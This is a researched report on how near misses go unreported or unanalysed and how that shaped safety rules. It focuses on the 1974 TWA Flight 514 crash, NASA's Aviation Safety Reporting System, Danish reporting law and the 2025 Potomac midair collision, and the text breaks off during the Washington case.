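# Near misses that never became public, and what they did to safety rules

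## What a near miss is and how one stays unknown

A near miss, or close call, is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. The term comes from safety science, the study of how accidents happen in places such as factories, aircraft, power stations and hospitals. Near misses share many of their causes with accidents and are much more common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. An organisation that learns of a near miss can fix a fault before it causes serious harm.

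Suppose a delivery driver backs a van out of a customer's drive just as a child cycles past behind it. The van's rear sensor beeps, the driver brakes and the child rides on. This is a near miss. It would have been an accident if the van had hit the child. An incident is any safety event, whether or not it caused harm, so the term covers both. A safeguard is anything that helps prevent a hazard from causing harm, such as a device, a procedure, a filter or a person. The van had four safeguards: a company rule that drivers reverse in and leave forwards (which this driver ignored), the driver's look over the shoulder, the sensor, and an automatic brake. The safety regime is the set of laws, regulators, reporting duties and working practices that govern a hazardous activity. For vans, it includes driving tests, vehicle inspections, the duty to report a collision, and whatever the firm does about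 drivers who ignore its rules.

Other sources define these terms differently, so figures from two industries are rarely directly comparable. European aviation law, as reproduced in *Sensors and Measurements for UAV Safety*, a review of drone safety, excludes accidents from its definition of an "incident" and defines a "serious incident" as one with a high probability of an accident. Article 6 of the NIS2 Directive, the European Union's 2022 cybersecurity law, excludes near misses from its definition of an incident. In *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the US National Academy of Engineering asked participants at one of its workshops not to confuse near misses with precursors, the wider class of events and conditions that can lead up to an accident, and suggested thinking of a near miss as an almost complete progression of events.

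Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, also treat an accident as a sequence in which one failure opens the way to the next, and a near miss as that sequence cut off shortly before its end. They concede that how shortly is partly a matter of judgement. They also want organisations to collect reports of dangerous conditions, such as a heavily corroded safety valve or a loose scaffold, because workers are less likely to report something that has not yet "happened". They cite research in the chemical industry in which 68% of respondents were unsure what counted as a near miss. This report uses the term in the narrower sense, for events only, so a corroded valve counts only once the pressure rises and something other than the valve prevents an accident.

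### Four ways to drop out of sight

*Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices* (Manheim, 2021) reports what biosafety officers said about how their laboratories record accidents. It begins by distinguishing three ways an accident can go uncounted, all of which apply to near misses.

Sometimes nobody detects the event. A driver with the radio on misses a child by a metre and drives off without noticing. Manheim points out that no survey can recover such cases, since nobody knows they happened. Even events that do harm can take a long time to discover. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) quotes an IBM figure of 181 days as the average time to discover a data breach. An intruder who takes nothing leaves less evidence to find.

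Sometimes a person notices the event but doesn't report it. A driver who saw the child, for example, may not want to explain to a manager why the van was in reverse. Fear of losing one's job is the obvious motive, but the officers in Manheim's survey also named lost funding, awkward reporting procedures and social pressure. Both this silence and failure to notice events add to under-reporting, the share of events that should be recorded but aren't.

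In other cases, the driver reports the near miss but the firm keeps the report to itself, so other firms that run the same van with the same blind spot never learn about the problem. Manheim considers this loss the easiest to quantify, because one can ask institutions where their reports go. The law sometimes helps firms keep reports private. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers that avoided disclosing product defects by obtaining protective orders or confidential settlements in court. They add that firms that fear litigation may write less down in the first place.

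Manheim's list leaves out a fourth possibility, that the record exists but nobody analyses it. Suppose the van has a camera that films every delivery, and the firm wipes the footage each month without watching it. Much larger organisations have done the equivalent. Gnoni and Saleh recall that warning events had recurred before the losses of both the Challenger and Columbia space shuttles, and that procedures at NASA, the US space agency, did not reveal how dangerous those events were. People at NASA knew that foam kept striking the shuttle, but after Columbia was lost, investigators found that the agency had no process for regularly tracking its warning signs.

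A retrospective review searches old logs or records for events that nobody noticed when they happened, and it can uncover some of these cases. Outsiders can do one if they have access to the records. The New York Times searched a NASA database of aviation safety reports and found that the number of near misses in it had more than doubled in a decade. On the security blog Shostack + Friends, the writer was glad to see outsiders use the database but asked why a newspaper had to do the counting, while allowing that NASA might have done it too.

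### What each kind of reporting misses

Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to report events above a stated threshold. Wei and Heim looked at nine US industries with established reporting systems and found that the threshold is generally severe harm, such as a death or a serious injury, which excludes near misses almost by definition. Canada, however, requires laboratories to report incidents with human pathogens and toxins even when nobody was exposed. In *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) counted 928 events between 2016 and 2022, of which 355 were confirmed non-exposures. Companies can also try to stay below any threshold. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification rules, and Wei and Heim cite research showing that companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken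 the encryption key.

Voluntary reporting can capture events below the threshold, but only from people who choose to take part. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since the 1970s for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. It has received more than two million reports. Part of its appeal is limited immunity, a promise not to penalise people for unintended errors that they report promptly. When the US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, 23 of about 800 railroads joined. Even when many people take part, voluntary totals are hard to interpret. The New York Times acknowledged that it could not tell whether the doubling it found reflected worse safety or more reporting.

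A report can be confidential whether or not it is compulsory. In confidential reporting, the recipient may know who reported but removes names before anyone else sees the report. In anonymous reporting, not even the recipient knows. Anonymity removes more of the fear of reporting, but Gnoni and Saleh observe that a named reporter can answer follow-up questions and supply the circumstances needed to understand the event. A confidential scheme keeps that benefit only if employees trust whoever holds the names, because those who don't will still say nothing. Wei and Heim write that aviation workers trusted NASA partly because it does not regulate airlines.

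Automatic reporting can capture near misses that people are afraid to report. Airlines routinely check flight recorders for moments when an aircraft strayed outside its normal limits, and Gnoni and Saleh think nuclear and chemical plants could do much more of this kind of monitoring. But a sensor records only what somebody decided to measure. Van Steen and colleagues describe an employee who reports a fraudulent email. The log contains the suspicious link, but somebody has to ask the employee what made them suspicious. Automatic systems also produce so much data that a near miss can easily go unnoticed.

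### Safeguards or luck

Once a near miss becomes known, people can still disagree about what it means. The delivery firm might conclude from the incident with the van and the child that its sensor works, or that a driver broke the rule, did not look, and would have killed someone if the sensor had not beeped. Robin Dillon-Merrill, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, who study how people judge such events, call a near miss "resilient" when people credit good prevention and "vulnerable" when they credit luck. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace health specialists, adds that these terms describe two ways of seeing an event more than two kinds of event, and that most people find near misses more reassuring than alarming.

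Numbers alone do not settle the disagreement. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) described a month of automatic surveillance data from four airports. No two aircraft collided on the taxiways, but at John F. Kennedy International Airport in New York, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision eight times, out of 148,883 occasions on which aircraft came near each other. The second figure is the denominator, the number of flights, experiments or (for AI) model runs with which one compares a count of events. The near misses at Kennedy can accurately be described as one in about 18,600, which sounds like a system that works, or as eight in a month at one airport, which sounds like a system that will sooner or later produce a collision.

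Deliberate attacks make the problem harder, because an attacker can also fail through incompetence. In 2016 thieves tried to steal nearly a billion dollars from Bangladesh's central bank with fraudulent payment orders. As van Steen and colleagues retell it, a Deutsche Bank employee noticed that one order had "fandation" for "foundation" and asked about it, which prevented further losses of some $850 million to $870 million. A safeguard worked, because an alert person caught the error, but it depended on the thieves making one. An attack can also fail without any safeguard acting. Van Steen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of malware built for a newer version of some software than the victim had managed to install. The NIS2 Directive covers both situations by defining a near miss as an event that was "successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise".

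Blocked misuse is an attempt to use an AI system for harm, stopped by a safeguard or the company. Failed misuse is an attempt that nobody stopped but that did not achieve the intended harm. It helps to keep the two apart because a company that counts failed cases as blocked ones will think its defences are better than they are.

### Counting the safeguards that still stand

The number of safeguards left when the event stopped is a better guide than the harm done. The count includes the safeguard that stopped the event and any later ones that the danger never reached. The van's four safeguards, in order, are the rule, the look, the sensor and the brake.

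| What happened | Safeguards still standing | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| The driver follows the rule and leaves forwards | 4 | None |
| The driver reverses, looks round and sees the child | 3 | None |
| The driver does not look; the sensor beeps | 2 | None |
| The driver does not hear the beep; the brake comes on by itself | 1 | None |
| Mud covers the sensor, which also controls the brake; the child happens to stop and tie a shoe | 0 | None |

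If a log ranked these mornings by harm, they would all rank equally. Worse, a morning when the van backed into a dustbin in an empty street would rank highest.

European aviation authorities have had to score events on this principle since January 2021. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020), an assessor disregards the actual outcome and judges the worst accident the event was likely to have led to and how close it came to happening. The assessor grades the severity of that accident with a letter, up to X for an extreme catastrophe. To judge closeness, the assessor goes through eight barriers of unequal weight (aircraft and equipment design counts 5, warning systems 3, a last-moment recovery 1), adds up the weights of those that stopped the event or still remained, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 9, where 0 means the accident happened.

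Suppose two airliners, one of them with more than 100 passengers, nearly collide in the air. If a cockpit warning prevents the collision and the later barriers remain, the weights are 3, 1 and 1. Their total of 5 gives a score of X3 and a risk value of 1,000. If the warning fails and a pilot swerves at the last moment, the weights total only 2, which gives a score of X1 and a risk value of 100,000. The scheme rates the second event as 100 times as serious as the first, although nobody is harmed in either.

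The method has weaknesses. Safeguards can fail together, as the mud on the van's sensor caused two of them to do, so a count that treats them as independent understates the risk. Assessors often cannot know whether an untested barrier would have held, and the European rules let them assume that it would. The rules also list "providence" among the protections, with a weight of 1, so an escape by pure luck gets the same score as a last-second swerve by a skilled pilot. To address this, Gnoni and Saleh suggest that organisations should consider how close each near miss came to an accident and also select for closer study those stopped by chance alone.

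The cases below come from aviation, nuclear forces between 1961 and 1983, biological laboratories, and a chemical plant at Institute, West Virginia. The aviation cases are a warning that stayed inside one airline in 1974 and near misses around Washington that were on record before 2025. Two more cases concern AI. One is a set of intrusions by AI agents, which companies discovered in their own logs in 2026, months after they happened. The other is misuse that failed or that companies blocked. The questions for each case are who knew, whom they told, how long disclosure took, and what changed in the safety rules afterwards.

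## Aviation, 1974: a warning kept inside one airline

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 flew into a mountain in Virginia while descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, outside Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and landed safely. TWA was unaware of the incident, though United knew about it. After the crash, the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which several other industries have since copied.

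### How Flight 514 descended too early

TWA Flight 514 was heading for Washington National Airport when controllers told the crew that crosswinds had stopped landings there. The captain and the airline's dispatcher agreed to divert to Dulles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, used the cockpit recording, the flight recorder and testimony to reconstruct the rest of the flight in its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975).

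About 80 miles from the airport, a controller turned the aircraft onto a course straight to runway 12. At 11:04, when it was level at 7,000 feet and 44 nautical miles away, the next controller cleared it for the approach without mentioning an altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, and the first officer, who was flying, started down at once.

An approach chart has two drawings, a map seen from above and a side view of the descent. The side view for runway 12 covered only the last few miles and gave an altitude of 1,800 feet. The map showed that aircraft had to stay higher until they passed a point called Round Hill, and that the minimum on one route to it was 3,400 feet. The captain noticed that figure on the way down but decided it did not apply because he was not on that route. In rough air the aircraft sank slightly below 1,800 feet. Seven seconds before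 impact, a horn warned that the ground was less than 500 feet below, and the captain called for more power. The controller, who had just seen an altitude of 2,000 feet on his radar, called the crew to check it and got no reply.

The crew and the controller had different ideas about who was keeping the aircraft clear of the ground. Pilots had become used to controllers steering them by radar, and the captain believed that if a controller cleared him for an approach without an altitude limit, it was safe to descend. The controller thought the crew was navigating for itself and would follow the chart. His handbook required him to give altitude limits to "radar arrivals" but did not define the term.

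The NTSB's five members disagreed about how much this mattered. Three attributed the crew's decision to unclear procedures, though they added that the map should have alerted the captain. The other two thought the flight was obviously a radar arrival and blamed the controller for not giving an altitude limit and the pilot for not asking for one. About half an hour before the crash, another airline's crew, also cleared for the approach from far out, had asked for the minimum altitude. The controller gave it and offered to guide them in by radar.

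### What United knew

In January 1974 an airline started a programme that let its pilots report safety incidents anonymously and promised not to punish them. The NTSB did not name the airline, but NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies it as United. In October a crew reported that they had expected a different approach to Dulles but were cleared for runway 12, and had descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, before reaching Round Hill. Their captain had looked at the side view on the approach chart and overlooked the higher minimum altitude on the map.

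Accounts differ on how the United crew escaped. According to the NTSB, they worked out their mistake after landing. *Early Warning*, a study of confidential reporting systems, says the weather was good, so they could see the mountain and correct their reading of the chart. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes a narrow miss. TWA's chart marked an obstacle of 1,764 feet near the crash site, so an aircraft at exactly 1,800 feet over that spot would have cleared it by 36 feet. If clear weather saved the United crew, as *Early Warning* suggests, they were lucky, because the clearance and the chart were just as misleading in good weather.

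United investigated the report and contacted Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) staff in the Dulles tower. Its representative believed afterwards that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and would watch flights on radar when they had time. The airline also asked several of its pilots to go through the approach, and all of them read the chart correctly. It concluded that it didn't need to recommend changes to the FAA, but it sent all its crews a notice. The notice explained that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own and told them to check the other minimum altitudes before starting down.

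Both checks reassured United more than they should have. The controller cleared Flight 514 at 44 miles, not 30. A pilot asked to study a chart on the ground is also more likely to read it correctly than one who has just changed destination and is flying through turbulent cloud.

The NTSB praised United's programme but called it "most unfortunate" that the incident had not been open to "uninhibited reporting" and investigation, which might have brought United's notice to other airlines in time. The FAA had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report unsafe flight procedures around airports. Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept such events to themselves because they feared punishment. The crash inquiry revealed the October incident, and the NTSB's report on it appeared 13 months after it happened.

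The FAA had known for years that its wording was ambiguous, so silence was only part of the problem. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967, and in July 1970 TWA itself wrote to the agency that the situation could lead to disaster. The FAA cautioned its controllers in an internal notice that December, then cancelled the notice the following June. At the hearing, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known of any potential misunderstanding, but the NTSB found that the evidence did not support this. United's report would have given the FAA one more warning about a problem it had already failed to fix. The report would probably have been more useful to pilots at other airlines, who could have learned which runway and which drawing to be careful with.

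### A reporting system outside the regulator

After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to fit devices that warn of approaching ground, required controllers to give altitude limits with this kind of approach, and rewrote the rules on what pilots should do after receiving a clearance. The NTSB's 14 recommendations, collected in the FAA's *NTSB Recommendations Relative to TWA Flight 514, December 1, 1974*, covered charts, definitions, weather warnings and controllers' duties, but not an incident reporting system.

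The FAA had already started a reporting programme in spring 1975, while the investigation was still going on. At first, people were to send reports to the FAA itself, which could also fine pilots and suspend their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the US pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's admission that these roles would discourage people from trusting the programme. In August 1975 the FAA agreed that NASA, which had no power to punish anyone in aviation, would receive and analyse the reports. NASA's system opened on 15 April 1976, about 18 months after the United incident.

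The process has changed little in principle. Anyone involved in aviation can report an event or a hazard. Two analysts, typically retired or experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. A strip at the top of the form has the reporter's name and contact details, so an analyst can telephone with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. Analysts remove anything from the text that could identify the people involved, and NASA destroys the original report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the current guidance, states that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management. This confidentiality does not cover reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names still on them.

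Reporters have two protections. The FAA may not use a report to NASA as evidence against them, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will also waive the penalty, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
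- the person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

If a pilot misreads an instruction and flies 500 feet too low, and a controller tells the FAA, the FAA can use the controller's evidence to record a violation. But it will not fine or suspend the pilot if the pilot produces a stamped strip from NASA and meets the other conditions. Controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

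When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an anonymized alert to whoever can fix it. It issues bulletins for urgent hazards and "For Your Information" notices for lesser ones, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly call. NASA cannot order repairs. After a 2023 notice about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA also publishes a searchable database of selected reports and a monthly newsletter for pilots, roughly the channel that United's warning lacked.

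By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. It generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, compared with about 400 in its early days. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to renew the programme's paperwork, puts the cost of processing at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report. About 85% of the expected reports come through airlines and other partners that forward their own staff's reports. An internal programme like United's can now send reports directly to the national one.

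NASA's alerts have not increased as fast as the reports it receives. In the first quarter, NASA issued 130 alerts from 1,464 reports, or one for every 11 (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976). The FAA and others replied to 108 and were acting on 70. In 2023, NASA issued 243 alerts from about 106,000 reports, or one for every 437, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. Early reporters may have already reported the most obvious hazards, and many reports now describe the same event or a personal mistake that no airport could fix. Still, the number of reports is a poor measure of how many hazards the system finds.

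### Denmark changes its law

The American system was new, so it doesn't allow a direct comparison of reporting with and without protection. Denmark allows a closer comparison because its rules changed twice.

Danish pilots had long filed reports with their regulator, but in 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced it to release the contents. Airlines objected, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to a presentation by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), which draws on an account by the head of incident investigation at the Danish air traffic service, explains that controllers feared sanctions, especially when they were partly at fault, so they were not reporting cases in which aircraft came too close together.

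Parliament changed the law unanimously in 2001. Denmark made reporting compulsory, where the United States had kept it voluntary, but it offered similar protection.

| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | None under this scheme | Yes, with a fine for failing to report |
| Deadline for protection | 10 days | 72 hours |
| What the reporter avoids | A fine or licence suspension | Prosecution and disciplinary action |
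| Main exclusions | Deliberate acts, crimes, accidents, incompetence, a recent violation | Accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, substance abuse |

Danish law also makes it an offence to disclose a reporter's identity. The regulator described the results in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. Reports of the kind that pilots had filed before rose by more than 75%. In 2002 the regulator received 3,617 reports. About 24% of them, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic control, a type of event that the regulator said people had not reported before. The definition covered only events that had *not* become accidents or official "incidents", so a harm threshold would miss them. Many of them showed a risk of aircraft or vehicles straying onto runways, and the regulator and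 the air traffic service began working on that risk.

The rise does not show which part of the law was responsible, because Denmark introduced a duty to report, immunity, secrecy and new forms all at once. Some of the increase may come from telling controllers what to report. The earlier fall is more informative about secrecy, since disclosure was the main thing that had changed. A Dutch case offers similar evidence about punishment. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off at Amsterdam when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The aviation journalist Julian Moxon reported that controllers then filed half as many incident reports, and quoted the head of the Dutch air traffic service: "We are still suffering because of it."

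None of these is a controlled experiment, but their results are consistent. People reported less when disclosure or prosecution became more likely, and more when the law protected them.

### Reports are not rates

Totals of voluntary reports, like the one the New York Times compiled, cannot show how often something happens, because people choose whether to report. Reports to NASA fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, which does not mean that flying became 39% safer. NASA interpreted a rise in reports in 2023 as a sign of a healthy safety culture, but it could equally have reflected more flights, more errors or easier forms. NASA does not check whether reports are true, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

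Immunity skews the sample further, because pilots have more reason to report an error to protect their licences if they think a controller noticed it. Better detection could therefore increase the number of reports even if pilots made no more mistakes. Paul Wilson of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told FlightGlobal that more than ten incidents probably go unreported for each one that a controller reports, but he was giving an impression rather than a measurement.

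The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs a voluntary programme for business aviation. When its figures declined in 2025, the ACSF listed seasonal effects and better compliance as possible causes, but cautioned that staff might just be reporting less (AIN, 2025). In a later review, it judged its data good enough to show where risk is concentrated but not how much the risk has changed (ACSF, 2026).

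A single report can be enough to identify a hazard. United's crew had supplied the runway, the altitude and the drawing that misled them, and an estimate of how often pilots made the same mistake would not have added much to the case for warning TWA. Measuring that rate would require automatic monitoring of every flight, like the taxiway surveillance at Kennedy airport. Even then, counts don't prevent accidents unless someone acts on them, as the 2025 collision over Washington would show.

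### Whether immunity protects carelessness

A more obvious drawback of immunity is that a careless pilot can escape a penalty by filling in a form. GAIN Working Group E, an aviation industry group that studied how to encourage reporting without excusing everything, quoted the American Law Institute's view that the prospect of punishment gives people an extra reason to take care. But it also cited the legal scholars Robinson and Grall, who argued that negligent people are unaware of the risk they are taking, so the threat of punishment arguably cannot deter them. That seems too strong, because someone who fears a fine may check the chart twice and discover a risk they would otherwise have missed.

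The better defence of immunity is that a regulator can punish only the mistakes it finds out about. If it punishes every honest mistake, it will hear about fewer of them and lose the chance to fix their causes. The working group recommends a "substitution test", one step in the psychologist James Reason's procedure for judging blame, to decide whether another person with similar training would have made the same error in the same circumstances. The two flights into Dulles came close to being a real substitution test, because two qualified captains at different airlines misread the same approach six weeks apart. Suspending the first captain would not have changed the chart, the clearance or the second captain's understanding of it.

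Both countries also limit what they forgive. The American waiver covers only inadvertent violations, and Rotor & Wing International notes that a 1982 appeals court ruling, *Ferguson v. NTSB*, long set the standard for what counts as inadvertent. Pilots who knowingly take a shortcut cannot rely on the waiver, even if they meant no harm. In Denmark, an employer can still retrain controllers or remove them from duty after a report, as long as the purpose is safety, not punishment.

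The systems differ most in how they deal with someone who keeps making mistakes. Danish investigators know who filed each report and can tell managers if it reveals diminished competence, gross negligence or substance abuse. NASA cannot do this once it has returned the strip. If a pilot reported the same dangerous habit every month and the FAA never heard of it from anyone else, nobody could connect the reports to one person. The United States accepted that risk to get reports that pilots might otherwise never have sent.

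## Washington, 2025: near misses recorded but not acted on

On 29 January 2025 a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. Unlike TWA's pilots in 1974, who lacked a warning that only United's crews had received, the FAA already had thousands of records of helicopters and airliners flying close together near the airport. The FAA also runs US air traffic control, and some of its own controllers had asked it to move the helicopter route.

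### A helicopter route under a landing path

Helicopters passing the airport used Route 4, which followed the east bank of the river and had a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Airliners landing on runway 33 descended across it. According to the NTSB's final accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at 200 feet over the bank would have passed about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent path. The gap shrank if the helicopter drifted towards the middle of the river. The FAA told investigators that it had not designed the routes to keep helicopters and airliners apart, but several Army pilots believed that staying below 200 feet would keep them clear of airliners.

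Controllers often told helicopter pilots to wait until an airliner had landed on runway 33, though no procedure required it. They also relied heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it.

On the night of the accident, one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although the tower had enough staff to split the work. He asked the jet's crew to switch from the main runway to runway 33, and about two minutes before the collision he told the helicopter crew about the jet. Their radio reception was poor, and they did not hear the word "circling", which would have indicated that the jet would turn. The helicopter's instructor said they had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation. In the last 20 seconds the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a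 microphone key and blocked the words "pass behind that". The jet's collision warning system announced "traffic" but did not tell the pilots to climb, because it suppresses such instructions below 900 feet. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

The NTSB listed the FAA's failures first in its statement of probable cause. The FAA had placed the route too close to a landing path, failed to review the route and the available data regularly, and failed to act on recommendations. The NTSB also blamed reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to avoid the jet, the tower's workload, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of errors in their altimeters.

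### What 15,214 encounters mean

The record of earlier encounters became public in March 2025, when the NTSB released its preliminary report. Analysts had reviewed radar data on 944,179 commercial operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. They found 15,214 occasions, about 13 a day, on which a helicopter and an airliner were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of these encounters, all involving arriving airliners, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

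The larger figure is not a count of near misses. A nautical mile is more than 6,000 feet, and helicopters using visual separation could legally come much closer than that. The radar data also do not show whether a pilot had the other aircraft in view, so nobody can use them to work out how many safeguards remained. The 85 closest encounters are a better guide to the danger, although some of those pilots may have been watching each other too. They amount to one in about 11,000 operations, or 0.009%. (The NTSB's table gives 0.004%, which does not match its own counts.)

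Other data suggested that helicopters regularly flew too high and too close to airliners. CBS News analysed FAA data and found that helicopters on the same routes came within 500 feet of airliners 99 times in 2024, and that one helicopter in ten was above the 200-foot limit. The NTSB found that 260 of 523 flights exceeded the limit at least once on the northern section of Route 4, where the collision happened.

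### Who held the records

The evidence was scattered across systems that different organisations had built for different purposes. Many entries went through ASIAS, a programme in which the FAA, airlines and other operators pool safety data.

| Record | Entries for the area around the airport | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | 85 close calls between airliners and helicopters, 2020–2024 | The airline; ASIAS members could request pooled data |
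| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 such close calls, 2011–2023 | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 such close calls, 2013–2024 | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | 33 such close calls, 1988–2024 | Anyone |
| FAA database of near collisions | 30 events, not all with helicopters, 1987–2021 | Anyone, but the FAA stopped adding to it in 2021 |
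| Airliners' flight recorders | 5,328 traffic alerts and 78 instructions to manoeuvre, all set off by helicopters, 2021–2024 | The airline and ASIAS |
| FAA tool that flags risky encounters | 874 events, 2022–2025 | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
| FAA archive of flight paths | 348 encounters within 500 feet, 2018–2025 | FAA air traffic staff |
| Army near-miss database | None | The Army |

The pilots' reports and the closest radar encounters both number 85 by coincidence. Several systems may have recorded the same event, so the rows can't be added to get a total number of events.

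Pilots had filed 16,116 reports about the airport in the period, and about one in 190 concerned a close call with a helicopter. Among the controllers' mandatory reports, it was about one in 1,900. Someone reading the reports in the order they arrived could easily have missed the pattern.

### The controllers who saw it coming

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area as the 2025 accident. Tower controllers set up a working group on helicopters and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from the runway 33 approach. Former members of the group told the NTSB that they raised the idea again in later years. One remembered hearing that the route had to stay "due to continuity of government operations or security". Investigators found no written record of the requests or of a reply.

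In 2022 the group made a more modest request, asking for three "hotspots" where collisions were more likely to be marked on the helicopter chart. It had identified them using encounters the FAA itself had flagged. One was where Route 4 met the runway 33 approach. The FAA's charting office accepted other changes the group had proposed but rejected the hotspots, because the term applied to movements on the ground and the chart's specification did not include hotspots.

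Pilots had also reported close calls with helicopters. Good Morning America, a US television programme, described a captain's 2013 report of coming within 200 feet of a military helicopter while approaching the airport. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, another captain reported passing about 300 feet above a helicopter without warning from controllers, and asked for better separation. That report was in NASA's public database.

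### Why nobody combined the records

Most of the organisations involved could see only part of the evidence. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet for American, reviewed its own pilots' reports and pooled data from ASIAS, which arrived three to six months late. It had no access to the FAA's radar measurements of how close aircraft came. About half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record traffic alerts for later analysis. Below 900 feet, their collision-avoidance systems gave no instructions to manoeuvre, so the automatic record was weakest close to the runway. ASIAS identified some risk further out, near two bridges. But its other figures could have been reassuring, because airliners near the airport received 13.9 instructions to manoeuvre per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7.

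The Army had even less information. It did not take part in ASIAS, ask the FAA for data or collect flight data from its helicopters to monitor safety. Its pilots had filed no near-miss reports about the area. They may not have known they had anything to report, because the FAA had no process for telling helicopter operators when their aircraft had set off an airliner's alarm. One operator changed its procedures after learning during the investigation that its helicopters had set off such alarms.

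The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to nearly all of the systems but missed the risk. Its staff examined the 874 flagged encounters one at a time and, the NTSB found, mostly checked whether people had followed the rules. This approach was bound to miss much of the danger around Route 4, where two aircraft could obey every rule and still come very close. The staff classified none of the 874 encounters as a near collision, even though pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. In 2022 the FAA introduced a process for studying patterns across many encounters, but withdrew it for revision after three months. By January 2026 it was using the process only in limited areas.

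Fear of punishment seems to have been a smaller obstacle to reporting here than in the 1970s, when it kept pilots and controllers quiet. The tower's controllers said they were comfortable reporting their concerns, and their reports and proposals support this. Some other air traffic staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would speak to investigators only after her retirement was final. She described mandatory reports that nobody had filed.

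The bigger problem was that nobody was required to count close encounters between helicopters and airliners at this airport, decide how many were too many, and answer for the result. More reports would not have changed that. Even a formal duty to look was not enough by itself. An FAA order required managers to review every helicopter chart annually, but the agency could not produce evidence of any review of Washington's, and apparently nobody had noticed the omission.

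The pattern could have been found before the crash, although it was easier to see afterward. Controllers had marked the right place on a map more than two years earlier, and the 75-foot gap could have been worked out from charts without any incident reports. The FAA also did this kind of analysis quickly once it tried. In April 2025, less than three months after the collision, it published a study that used its existing data to find conflicts between helicopter routes and other traffic at other US airports. The study left out Reagan National, which the FAA said it would review separately.

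### How the FAA and the Army answered

At the NTSB's hearing, FAA officials acknowledged that the air traffic organisation had missed the signs. One of its senior managers cited the reliance on visual separation as an example of a risk it had overlooked.

An Army instructor testified that pilots would not reasonably expect an altitude error of 50 or 70 feet to cause a catastrophe. That would be true on most routes, but on Route 4 such an error could use up nearly all the clearance. Another Army official said that defence policy required the Army to monitor flight data, but that the Defense Secretary's office had refused to pay for it. Lack of money may explain why the Army had no data of its own, but it explains less well why the Army did not ask the FAA for data or routinely use what was already public.

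### What had changed by December 2026

The FAA changed the routes first. It restricted the airspace immediately and, on 14 March 2025, removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport. It later removed the rest of Route 4 and all of Route 6, and created a new path further south with a defined width. It also added "cautionary areas" to the chart to mark heavy mixed traffic, much as the controllers had requested in 2022. A national audit of helicopter charts followed, and the FAA set itself a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the resulting updates.

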